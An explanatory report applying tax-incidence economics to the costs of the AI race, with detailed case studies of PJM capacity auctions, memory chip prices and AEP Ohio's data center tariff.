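# Who ultimately bears the costs of competitive AI development

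## How to work out who ends up paying

Competitive AI development, usually called a race, is the building of advanced AI systems by companies and governments that each fear a rival will get there first. The companies that train the models, known as developers, pay for much of it themselves, including chips, buildings, salaries and electricity. But some of the burden falls on people outside the race. Data centers, the halls of computers on which AI runs, draw power from grids that households share and bring noise and fumes to their surroundings. Models learn from books people wrote and from examples that low-paid workers labelled. Some jobs disappear, and an unsafe system can injure people who never used it. Faivre and Cen (2026) observe in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ways to tax the industry, that the people who cause such harms generally don't experience them.

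Whoever is billed for a cost may pass it on, so the bill alone doesn't show who ends up worse off. A utility that buys a new power line adds the cost to its rates. A firm whose rent goes up may raise its prices, hold down wages, or earn less. Since the nineteenth century, economists have had a method for tracing who bears a tax. They call the result its incidence, which is how a cost is divided among those who are worse off once prices, wages and contracts have adjusted. The method also works for costs other than taxes, with some changes.

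### Taxes

The first payer of a cost is the party that hands over the money or suffers the harm before anything adjusts. The final bearer is the party left worse off after everything has adjusted.

Lawmakers can collect a $10 tax on a $100 article from either the shop or the customer. A shop that has to send in the tax will try to charge more, while a customer who has to send it in will offer the shop less. Either way, there is a $10 gap between what the customer pays, including any tax, and what the shop keeps, and the market settles at the same two amounts. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, credit this point to Fleeming Jenkin, who made it in the early 1870s. The standard American example is the payroll tax, which the law splits equally between employer and employee. According to Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Tax Incidence*, economists usually think employees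 bear all of it, because employers pay lower wages than they otherwise would.

What does decide the split is how readily each side can walk away. Elasticity measures this: it is the percentage change in the quantity bought or sold when the price changes by one percent. (For demand the number is negative, since people buy less of a dearer thing, so the formulas below use its size and drop the sign.) Suppose the tax raises the customer's price by some part of the $10 and lowers the shop's takings by the rest. Customers cut their purchases in proportion to their part, and shops cut their sales in proportion to theirs. The two cuts have to match, because every purchase is also a sale. Solving for the customers' part gives the formula that Fullerton (2010), in *Six Distributional Effects of Environmental Policy*, takes over from tax theory to study pollution permits:

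buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 0.3 and a demand elasticity of 0.1, buyers bear 0.3 / 0.4, or three quarters, of the cost. That is $7.50 of the $10, which leaves $2.50 for sellers. As a check, the price buyers pay rises 7.5 percent, which at an elasticity of 0.1 cuts purchases by 0.75 percent, and the price sellers receive falls 2.5 percent, which at an elasticity of 0.3 cuts sales by the same 0.75 percent. If the two elasticities were swapped, buyers would bear $2.50 and sellers $7.50. The buyers' share, 75 percent in this example, is also called pass-through, the share of a cost that a seller recovers through higher prices.

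This model assumes many small sellers, none of whom can set the price. In Weyl and Fabinger's analysis, a monopolist, by contrast, loses the full amount of a small tax from its profits. Its customers also lose because the price rises, so the combined losses exceed the revenue from the tax.

*Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti, 2024) reviews two decades of studies whose findings about real taxes do not fit the model. When France cut its sales tax on sit-down restaurants, customers got about 13 percent of the benefit and the restaurants' owners about 55 percent, with workers and suppliers sharing the rest. When governments raise such taxes, customers bear most of the increase. One pair of elasticities cannot produce both results, and some of the asymmetry remained ten years later. Newer studies also cast doubt on the payroll example. They find that firms may bear most of the employer's half,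 possibly because workers would think it unfair for equally productive people to earn different wages for tax reasons. Who legally pays does seem to matter when buyers fail to notice a tax or when one side can evade it more easily.

The formula is useful for a first guess at direction and rough size, but a measured price is better where one exists. Benzarti's finding that prices rise more after tax increases than they fall after tax cuts also gives some reason to doubt that a price pushed up by a race would come all the way down when the race eased. That evidence is about taxes, though, and may not apply to electricity or chips.

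### Harms

Factory smoke also has a first payer, the person who breathes it. An externality is an uncompensated cost that an activity puts on people outside the transaction. *Externalities*, Helbling's explainer for the International Monetary Fund, describes a homeowner near a smokestack. The factory counts its fuel and wages but not the homeowner's lost comfort and medical bills, so it produces more than it would if it had to count everything. The loss is real in the sense that nobody else gains the health and clean air that the homeowner loses. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm, now called a corrective tax, and some current proposals to tax AI descend from it.

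Suppose a data center opens in a town and the price of electricity goes up. A nearby household pays more, although its air and water are unchanged. This is a price effect on bystanders (economists call it a pecuniary externality), meaning a loss to other buyers because someone's demand raised a shared price. Economists distinguish it from harms like smoke because every extra dollar the household pays goes to the owner of a power plant, so money changes hands but nothing is used up. The high price even does some good, since it encourages people to save power they hardly need and gives investors a reason to build another plant. Holcombe and Sobel (2001), in *Public Policy Toward Pecuniary Externalities*, argue that politicians don't distinguish between the two kinds of effect and create waste when they try to prevent price effects.

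That argument is about whether society as a whole is poorer. A household that cannot pay its bill is still worse off, and for incidence its loss counts in full. Higher bills can also make society as a whole poorer, as Lee and Schmalz (2026) show in *Data Centers and Electricity Bills*. In their small model, data centers push up the price of power while the supply of electricity stays fixed. Households pay higher bills now and get the money back later, because the model returns the utilities' revenue to them. Households that can borrow in the meantime are no worse off. Those that have already borrowed as much as their houses will support have to cut other spending. This lowers the value of their houses and so the amount they can borrow, which forces them to cut spending again. Returning enough of the revenue when bills are high prevents this loss.

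The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate costs in dollars. Its benign case also depends heavily on the refund. In most places, the people who struggle with power bills don't own power plants, so they lose money whether or not there is waste.

The distinction matters most for deciding what to do. The obvious aim with smoke is to reduce it, but with a price effect it may be enough to divide the cost differently or compensate the people who lose money.

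### Who gets stuck with a cost

In the tax formula, the larger share falls on whichever side, buyers or sellers, responds less to price. People facing a harm can do more than buy less. They can leave, bargain, sue, or join others to make trouble, and the harm tends to fall on those who can't easily do any of these.

Leaving fits the textbook account most closely. Fullerton points out that a policy which shrinks an industry hurts people who own something that can't easily be used elsewhere, such as a particular kind of land or skill. Houses are the clearest case. He cites a summary of 19 American studies in which a one-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of a flood lowers a house's value by 0.6 percent. Whoever owns the house when the news comes out bears the whole loss, because later buyers pay less to live with the same risk. If tenants can move easily, rents fall and the landlord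 bears the harm, but if moving is expensive, they stay and bear it themselves. Lee and Schmalz add that moving takes money, which the households under most strain would have to borrow. *Who Bears the Economic Burdens of Environmental Regulations?* (Fullerton and Muehlegger, 2019) lists limited mobility among the conditions that change who bears the cost of a rule, along with weak competition, exposure to foreign trade, evasion and corruption.

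In 1960, Ronald Coase responded to Pigou by arguing that the parties can bargain away the waste without a tax if it is clear who has the right to do what, negotiating costs little, and both sides know the facts. In Helbling's illustration, a landlord pays a polluter to pollute less and recovers the money by charging higher rents. The landlord pays because the polluter holds the right to pollute. If the landlord had a right to clean air, the polluter would pay the landlord instead. An efficient bargain can therefore leave the cost where it fell, on whoever lacked the right at the start. Many of the people affected by AI development never get to bargain. For example, a writer may not know that a training set of millions of books includes theirs.

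A lawsuit can shift a cost back to the party that caused it, but only if the victim can trace the harm to a defendant, find a law that forbids it, and wait for the case to finish. The defendant must also be able to pay. If it is judgment-proof, meaning its assets and insurance are smaller than the harm, the victim bears the rest of the loss.

People who each lose a little have trouble organizing to fight the loss. If a million households each lose $20 a year, the total is $20 million, but no single household has reason to spend more than $20 a year fighting it. The one company on the other side has the whole sum at stake, so it can justify hiring lawyers and attending every hearing. It is also hard to organize people to protect clean air and quiet, because a neighbor who stays home gets as much of them as one who goes to the meeting.

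### What the hurry adds

A race changes incidence mostly through timing. Say demand for something rises by 5 percent at the old price. The price has to go up until buyers have cut back enough, and sellers have brought out enough more, to close the gap. The same steps that gave the tax formula now give:

rise in price ≈ increase in demand / (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity)

In the short run, a power plant or chip factory cannot raise its output much, and its customers cannot cut back much. If the elasticities of supply and demand are both 0.1, the 5 percent increase in demand raises the price by 5 / 0.2, or 25 percent. A household that used to spend $100 now spends about $122 and gets 2.5 percent less. If suppliers have a few years to build, so that the supply elasticity is 1, the same increase raises the price by 5 / 1.1, or about 4.5 percent, and the household spends about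 $104.

If the demand would have come anyway, only later, then roughly 20 of the 25 points are due to haste, which moves the demand into years when supply cannot respond. During those years other buyers lose, and the gain goes to those who already own the scarce plants, factories and sites with grid connections. The price may well drop once new capacity arrives, but the owners keep what they collected in the meantime. Developers also pay the high price, but they chose the timing and expect something in return.

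Both formulas are approximations for small changes, so they are less accurate for a jump as large as 25 percent. They also apply to market prices, but regulators set most household electricity rates based on the utility's costs. Under that system, a new customer can lower rates by sharing the fixed cost of wires and plants. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that each 10 percent increase in American data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 percent. A few months earlier, Lee and Schmalz had written that the data largely reject the cost-sharing explanation, and pointed to northern Virginia, Illinois and Ohio, where bills have risen faster than the national average. Both could be right, since the national average could fall slightly even if prices rise steeply where data centers are concentrated.

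Memory chips show who pays in the short run in a market without a regulator. DRAM is the working memory in phones, laptops and servers, and AI data centers have been driving up its price since 2025. Contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and about 40 percent in the third, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The firm's forecasts for the fourth quarter range from 10 to 20 percent, which would leave prices at 2.8 to 3 times their first-quarter level. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that chipmakers keep moving production toward servers, and that phone makers, short of memory and paying more for it, are making fewer phones. The chipmakers gain from the higher prices, and Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) puts the industry's third-quarter revenue at more than $192.6 billion,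 up 24.5 percent from the previous quarter. The big cloud companies are paying more too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage take 47 percent of their capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while the total grows by half. For every $100 they spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, with memory rising from $47 to $102 and everything else falling from $53 to $48. Some buyers are partly protected, since nearly half of DRAM purchases come under long-term agreements that cap the price. Part of the shortage comes from manufacturers restricting shipments, as Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, and sellers who can hold goods back have more influence over the price than the formula allows them.

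### Six questions

To follow any one of these costs from start to finish, ask:

1. Who caused it? Often there are several candidates, such as a developer that wanted power quickly and a utility that overestimated how much.

2. Who paid first?

3. How did the cost move? It may travel through a price, a wage, a rent, a contract or a court judgment. Sometimes it stays put, and then the first payer is the final bearer.

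4. Who bore it in the end? Rate cases and lawsuits take years, so the honest answer is sometimes provisional.

5. How much of it is due to racing? The comparison is with the same AI built at an unhurried pace, and nobody can observe that world. Even good measurements tend to answer a neighboring question. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), for instance, treats the release of new AI models as a sudden shock to electricity demand and looks for the effect on local wholesale prices. That can separate AI's part from everyone else's, but a model released without any rival in sight would draw power too.

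6. Which rule changed where the cost landed? It could be a utility's rate schedule, a pollution permit, a clause in a contract or a ruling on copyright. The same harm under a different rule can have a different final bearer.

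## Capacity prices on the PJM electricity grid

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid and wholesale electricity markets for 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. About 67 million people live in its territory, which includes most of Virginia, the state with the most data center capacity. PJM doesn't own power plants or sell electricity to households. One of its jobs is to make sure that enough plants will be available on the hottest afternoon of a future summer, and it charges electricity suppliers for this. The capacity price rose more than ninefold in a single auction, for the year that began in June 2025, and has stayed high since.

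### How a capacity auction works

A power plant usually earns most of its money by selling electricity. But some plants run only a few days a year, and their owners would close them without other income. PJM therefore pays owners a capacity price for promising that their plants will be available when demand peaks. At $300 per megawatt-day, an owner who promises 500 megawatts collects $150,000 a day, whether or not the plant runs.

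PJM sets the price for each June-to-May year by auction, normally three years ahead. It starts with a forecast of peak demand. Local utilities tell PJM which large new customers they expect. These customers, mostly data centers, have recently affected the forecast more than anything else, according to the R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*. PJM then adds a reserve large enough that it expects to run short on no more than one day in ten years.

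Each plant owner offers capacity at the lowest price they would accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first until it has enough, buying a little more when capacity is cheap and a little less when it is expensive. The most expensive offer it accepts normally sets the price for every accepted offer. If that offer is $300, a nuclear plant owner who would have accepted $20 also gets $300.

PJM bills electricity suppliers for capacity, and they recover the money from their customers. The charge depends on how much those customers draw during the five summer hours when demand on the grid is highest (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). Data centers don't bid in the capacity auction, and they pay the same price per megawatt as a supermarket, even when their arrival raised that price.

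A small example shows what this does to everyone else. Say ordinary customers need 95 megawatts and the price is $200, so they pay $19,000 a day. Data centers then ask for 5 megawatts, and PJM has to accept offers of up to $300. The total bill is now $30,000. The data centers pay $1,500 of it and ordinary customers pay $28,500, which is $9,500 more than before for the same 95 megawatts. If the data centers never open, PJM has still bought the extra 5 megawatts, and ordinary customers may have to cover the other $1,500 as well. (PJM can resell surplus capacity in smaller auctions later, so they may get some of this back.)

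### Five auctions

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, lists the prices from the last five auctions. The right-hand column applies them to a household that draws 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) when demand on the grid peaks.

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Temporary price cap | Household's cost per year |
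|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | yes | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | yes | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | yes | $356 |

The increase from $28.92 to $333.44 adds about $333 a year to the wholesale cost of supplying this household, though retail arrangements can reduce or delay the effect on bills. Many suppliers sell at prices they fixed in advance, and some utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auction. In the December 2025 round, these utilities accounted for 11,299 megawatts, compared with the 134,479 that PJM bought at auction. Lahvis and colleagues, however, describe New Jersey customers as fully exposed to PJM's prices. Average bills there rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of the capacity price.

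The temporary cap came from an agreement between PJM and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported an estimate that the cap cut the cost of the December 2025 auction by $9.9 billion, or 38 percent, and saved $13.1 billion over its first two auctions. The agreement spared customers a substantial part of the cost, at the expense of the power plant owners who would have received the money, before arguments about data centers began to change the rules.

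Even at these prices, PJM couldn't buy as much capacity as it wanted. The December 2025 auction fell 6,517 megawatts short of the target, the first miss since the auctions began in 2007, and the July 2026 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short. PJM still expected a reserve of 14.4 percent for 2027/28, which should be enough on an ordinary day, but the shortfalls leave less margin for a heat wave or a cold snap in which several plants break down.

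### How much data centers added

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the effect of data centers by calculating what each auction would have cost with the same offers from power plants but no data centers in the demand forecast. It subtracts this from the actual cost. Over the four auctions since the price jumped, the difference is $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent, the firm's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive. For the July 2026 auction alone, it is $6.3 billion out of $16.4 billion.

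Only part of the $29.4 billion is money that households paid directly because of data centers. The figure includes what data centers pay for their own capacity, which is the $1,500 in the small example. Much of the rest falls first on factories, offices and shops, which may pass some of it on through their prices.

The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones that had not yet been built, as Utility Dive reported. The split depends on the order in which the monitor removes customers from its calculation. Because the most expensive capacity sets the price for all of it, whichever customers are removed first will seem to have caused most of the increase. Removing the unbuilt data centers first brings the price most of the way down, which leaves only $0.3 billion for the existing ones. If the monitor had started with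 the existing ones, their share would probably have been larger. Still, the order it chose fits the complaint that customers are paying for data centers that may never open.

Utilities may never serve most of the connection requests they now have, according to an argument reported by RTO Insider. A developer who fears losing a race has good reason to request power early and in several places, because an unused request costs little compared with a year's delay. The utility that passes the request on to PJM has had little reason to be skeptical, since customers across the whole region share the cost of a forecast that turns out too high. PJM has since begun to require some minimum commitment from large customers before it counts them in the forecast for the next three years. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the next forecast showed lower near-term demand.

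The high price has causes besides data centers. Lahvis and colleagues trace the jump in 2025/26 to both forecast growth in demand and obstacles to new power plants. PJM also became stricter that year about how much of a plant's capacity it counts, to allow for failures in extreme weather.

Some critics blame PJM itself. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data about power and data centers, so an independent check of that number would be welcome. In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Greene and Willey (2026) argue that the market came to depend too heavily on short-term prices, and that the price spikes are not evidence against competition itself.

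The two sides' claims are partly compatible because, when supply can barely grow, either less data center demand or a better model could have prevented some of the same costs. The $29.4 billion and the $12 billion therefore overlap by an unknown amount, and subtracting one from the total does not give the other. But the critics are right in one respect about who bears the cost. The single auction, in which a shortage caused by a few new customers raises the payment to every existing plant, was a design choice, and a different design could have put more of the cost on those customers.

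### The price of the electricity itself

Suppliers pay PJM for capacity, for the electricity that plants generate, and for transmission. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reported in August 2026 that these costs together had reached $56.7 billion so far that year, up 46 percent. Data centers account for a much smaller share of that total than of the capacity auction costs alone.

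In *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimated how data centers affect the price of electricity itself across the continental United States. They collected the running costs of 3,368 coal, gas and oil units and calculated the cheapest way to meet each region's demand, hour by hour, with and without data centers. In 2025 the average coal unit cost about $31 per megawatt-hour to run, the average gas unit $47 and the average oil unit $356. An extra data center therefore raises the price little on a mild night, when cheap plants are idle, but a lot on a hot afternoon when the next plant in line burns oil.

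According to the model, existing data centers have raised wholesale electricity prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide, and by considerably more in the regions where they cluster. By 2028, the increase could reach 50 percent if developers build the data centers they have proposed and use them heavily, or about 20 percent with a more moderate build-out. The high scenario adds $10 to $40 per megawatt-hour to monthly average prices.

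These figures depend on some large assumptions. Nobody outside the industry knows how heavily data centers use their connections, so Kay and colleagues tried several patterns of use. They also had to estimate the size of about a third of the sites. The model holds the flow of power between regions fixed, so it leaves out extra imports from a neighboring region with spare plants, which would reduce the increase.

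Of the results in these studies, the gap between 20 and 50 percent comes closest to measuring the cost of building data centers faster. It compares two rates of building in the same year, although the scenarios also differ in how intensively the data centers run. The market monitor's baseline has no data centers at all, not even those that host email and video, so it is little help in estimating how much customers would have paid if the same AI had arrived over fifteen years.

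### Where the money goes

Existing plants supplied nearly all of the capacity in the December 2025 auction. New plants and upgrades supplied 774 of the 145,777 megawatts, or about half of one percent, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. Gas plants made up 43 percent of the total, nuclear plants 21 percent and coal plants 20 percent. The owners of existing plants therefore gain the most from a high capacity price, because they receive several times more for a commitment they were mostly making already. Whether their shareholders or others keep the gain depends on contracts the owners signed earlier.

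There is a case for paying existing plants the higher capacity price. A plant that is about to close is as useful to the grid as a new one of the same size, and a higher price may persuade its owner to keep it open. Higher prices should also encourage companies to build new plants. If they did so quickly, customers would pay high prices for a few years and get a larger supply in return.

So far few companies have come forward to build new power plants. Lahvis and colleagues give several reasons. Permits take a long time, and worldwide demand for generating equipment has made new gas plants much more expensive. The auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a plant has to earn back its cost over decades. Investors also don't know how many of the expected data centers will be built or how PJM's rules will change next. Meanwhile, PJM expects peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in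 2026 to 183 in 2030. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who warned after the July auction of "an intervention doom loop." A cap or an emergency purchase may help customers this year but make investors more nervous about the next.

This is close to the short-run case in the previous section's formula, where supply can't respond to a small increase in demand, so the adjustment comes almost entirely through a higher price. Households can't respond much either. A large customer with its own generators can avoid part of the charge by switching to them during the five hours used to calculate it, but few families know which hours those are until afterward.

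### Attempts to charge data centers instead

In January 2026 the governors of all 13 PJM states and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council issued joint principles for the grid. In March several technology companies pledged at the White House to protect other customers from higher prices. Bowring argues that the companies can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules, because anyone who joins the common auction affects the price for everyone.

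The market monitor proposes taking data centers out of the ordinary capacity auction. A large new customer would first look for its own generation. If it had none, PJM would buy capacity for it in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. In the small example, ordinary customers would go back to paying $200, and the data centers would pay whatever it took to get 5 more megawatts. The long contracts would also leave data centers with the risk that their plans change. How well this protects other customers largely depends on whether the extra capacity is new. If a data center signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant, that plant is no longer available to everyone else, and the price in the ordinary auction may still rise.

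PJM chose a more limited plan, called a reliability backstop procurement. It would leave the ordinary auction unchanged and make a one-time purchase to fill the gap of 6,831 megawatts from July 2026. Sellers could get contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, about 70 percent above the July price. At that limit, filling the whole gap would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years, before any offsetting income.

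Most of the argument has been about who would owe this money. Under the first version, set out in a July 31 board letter (PJM, 2026), state regulators could direct how to divide the charges. If a state gave no direction, PJM would divide them among electricity suppliers according to their customers' share of peak demand, with an adjustment for the large new loads in the forecast. Households could still have ended up paying for part of a data center's capacity. Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that the long-term cost to customers could reach $562 million, according to *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* (Azhar, 2026).

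The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve PJM's rules. On September 29, the day before PJM had intended to start taking bids, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported that the commission's concerns centered on how costs would be divided. In October FERC also rejected most of a related plan, which would have let PJM cut off power to large customers in a shortage if they hadn't brought matching new generation. The commission said that this intruded on states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

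PJM filed an amended reliability backstop proposal on October 29 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). Suppliers would now pay according to the growth in large loads in their area, measured from the actual peak of summer 2026 to the forecast for 2028/29. Local utilities would report that growth and have to treat it as firm. A supplier that left PJM would still owe its share. Bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, with results on May 10.

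This matches who pays first much more closely to who causes the cost. But the charge still goes to suppliers, and PJM does not control how they divide it among their customers. If a state lets a supplier spread the cost across all its customers, a household in an area with many data centers could be worse off than under the old rule, which shared more of the cost with areas that had none. The next section covers the utility tariffs that determine how the cost is divided.

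### From 6,800 megawatts to 630

PJM will recalculate the size of the purchase before buying anything. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported on November 3 that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated the target could fall from about 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630. Utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads. At the price limit, 630 megawatts would cost about $128 million a year instead of $1.4 billion.

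The forecasts may have shrunk because high forecasts were about to become expensive. Suppose two areas each expect large loads to grow by 3,000 megawatts, so each would pay half of the backstop. If one area's utility reports only 1,000, that area pays a quarter. The target also falls, so the total cost does too. A utility used to lose nothing by passing on a doubtful request, but now it has to explain to its regulator why local suppliers are paying for it. The dates are also reasonably consistent with this explanation. The July version already linked part of the charge to large loads in the forecast, and PJM presented the stronger version to its members on October 22.

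The fall may also have other causes. The near-term forecast had already come down early in 2026, when PJM tightened its vetting, months before it filed the backstop plan. Opposition to data centers has grown, and developers have canceled some major projects, as the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS noted in July. Some of the cuts may be delays, with the same buildings now due in 2030. The prospect of paying probably made utilities check their lists more carefully, but nothing published so far shows how much of the fall it caused.

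One way to find out would be to check which projects the utilities dropped from their forecasts. If these had no land, signed contract or equipment on order, the old forecast was inflated, and the threat of a bill may have helped correct it. If many are already under construction, utilities are underreporting demand, and the grid will be short of power when the projects open. Everyone will then pay the cost later, through higher prices in 2028.

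If the forecast was inflated, the excess may have added less to customers' costs in the July auction than one would expect. PJM was so short of capacity that a forecast 6,200 megawatts lower would still have left it about 630 megawatts short, and the price would probably still have been at or near the cap. A much larger cut would have been needed to bring the price down. The monitor's $6.3 billion figure comes from removing all data centers, including those already running.

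### The December auction

The next ordinary auction, for 2029/30, is due to open on December 9, 2026. PJM had planned to leave new data center demand out of it but dropped the plan after FERC's October ruling, so that demand is back in the forecast. The separate purchase meant to deal with part of it won't begin until spring. Liu reports that the auction price must fall between $181.91 and $337.83, and that the market monitor expects the current forecast to add $5 billion to $10 billion to the cost.

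On November 27 the consumer advocates of Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania asked FERC to postpone the auction and to order a separate one for data centers. PJM opposes this. According to The Baltimore Focal's *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026), PJM's lawyers argue that the uncertainty about data centers is no different from other uncertainty in its forecasts, and its board chair, Paula Conboy, has warned that a late change would disrupt the market and that leaving out data center demand could weaken reliability. Conboy also points to the price cap as protection, but the advocates reply that a cap limits the price of each megawatt and not the number of megawatts PJM buys.

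Holding the capacity auction shortly before the year of delivery would at least improve the demand forecast. The utility company Exelon has asked FERC for this kind of "prompt" auction, as Howland (2026) reported in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*. The forecast would include fewer data centers that will never be built, because the real ones would already be under construction. However, developers would have no time to build a power plant in response to the auction price.

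FERC had not ruled on the postponement by December 4. It has given the parties until December 17 to respond to the complaint, two days after bidding is due to close. The advocates warn that FERC may be unable to order a new auction or refunds once the results are in.

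## Ohio's data center tariff and the White House ratepayer pledge

Besides capacity, an electricity bill pays for the wires and substations that bring power to a building. These belong to a local utility with no competitors, so a state commission decides what it may charge. Around Columbus, Ohio, that utility is AEP Ohio, an American Electric Power (AEP) subsidiary with about 1.5 million customers. According to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*, data centers in central Ohio drew about 100 megawatts in 2020 and 600 in 2024, and the company expected 5,000 by 2030. Since July 2025, large new data centers have had to guarantee payment for most of the capacity they reserve on AEP Ohio's network, whether or not they use it.

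### How a utility recovers the cost of its wires

The commission first adds up what the network costs for a year. The total includes wages, repairs, taxes, part of the original price of the equipment, and a profit on the money the utility has invested. It then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, often according to how much each class draws when demand peaks. Finally, it turns each class's share into rates, which for a large customer usually include a charge for every kilowatt of its highest demand.

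A power line costs about the same whether it is full or half empty, so each customer's share depends on how many others are paying. Imagine a utility whose network costs $100 million a year. It serves 500,000 households, which together draw 600 megawatts at the peak, and businesses that draw 400. A data center then asks for 250 megawatts, and the utility builds lines and substations that add $10 million a year. If the utility charges the same for every megawatt, the cost divides like this:

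| | Network cost per year | Megawatts paying | Cost per megawatt | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $100 million | 1,000 | $100,000 | $120 |
| It arrives and pays | $110 million | 1,250 | $88,000 | $106 |
| It never arrives | $110 million | 1,000 | $110,000 | $132 |
| It never arrives but pays for 85 percent | $110 million | 1,212.5 | $90,700 | $109 |

If the data center arrives and stays, each household saves $14 a year. If it never arrives or leaves early, each household pays $12 extra for equipment nobody uses, which is called a stranded cost. In the last row, the data center has signed a contract to pay for 85 percent of the capacity it reserved, and households save money even though the site is empty.

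The saving also depends on how much the new equipment costs. If it added $30 million a year rather than $10 million, households would pay about $125 each even with the data center running at full power. They would break even at $25 million.

The utility has less reason than its customers to worry about a data center site sitting empty, because it earns a profit on what it builds and customers usually cover the cost whether or not the site is used. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, in *Retooling Ohio* (2026), contrasts this with competitive companies, whose shareholders lose money on a bad investment.

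### What new data centers sign

In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio. It later reported inquiries for more than 30,000 megawatts, about three times the recent peak demand of all its customers. In May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a tariff, or set of rates and terms of service, only for data centers.

Two groups offered PUCO competing settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the manufacturers' energy group backed one that treated all electricity-intensive customers alike. It applied to customers starting at 50 megawatts, with lower minimum payments and easier exit terms, as Evans (2025) reported in *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility’s data center billing plan*. AEP Ohio, PUCO's own staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed a stricter one for data centers only. PUCO (2025) chose the stricter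 settlement in July and refused to reconsider in September.

The tariff covers new data centers and expansions of 25 megawatts or more. AEP Ohio counts the buildings on a site together, so splitting a site into smaller buildings doesn't avoid the tariff. A contract runs for a start-up period of up to four years, followed by eight more years.

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets the minimum payment on a sliding scale that rises with contracted capacity, up to 85 percent of that capacity. This is a little more lenient than news reports often suggest when they give the minimum as at least 85 percent. A customer that contracted for 50 megawatts and used nothing would pay for 36.25 megawatts, or 72.5 percent, and the minimum reaches 85 percent only at about 117 megawatts. A customer that has been using a lot of power must also pay for at least 85 percent of its highest demand over the previous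 11 months.

A customer can end its contract five years after the start-up period ends if it pays another three years of minimum charges. With a four-year start-up, the nine years of service and three years of exit fees add up to the 12 years in the original contract. A customer that cancels before its connection is ready, or delays by more than a year, must repay everything AEP Ohio spent on construction for it.

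A company that promises to pay for 12 years could go bankrupt before then, so the tariff requires collateral equal to half of the minimum charges for the whole contract. A company facing $200 million in minimum charges would have to post $100 million. Customers with strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral are exempt, which should spare the largest technology companies. If a weaker company failed early and nobody took over its capacity, other customers could still have to pay for some of the uncovered half.

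### From 30,000 megawatts to 5,642

To stay in the queue, a developer had to control a specific site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for an engineering study. Developers did so for 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites. When AEP Ohio then offered them contracts, they signed for 5,642 megawatts, New Project Media reported in *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

More than half of the original 30,000 megawatts therefore disappeared before anyone had to sign a long contract. Since $100,000 is trivial for a company planning a large data center, many of these requests were probably never firm plans. That fits the previous section's account of developers who request power in several places because they fear losing time to a rival.

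The drop from 13,023 to 5,642 megawatts is harder to interpret. Some developers who wanted to build may have found the terms too expensive and gone to another state or decided to generate their own power. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff penalizes large customers who could adjust their demand to help the grid. If the tariff drove away data centers that would have stayed and paid, existing customers lost the saving in the table's second row.

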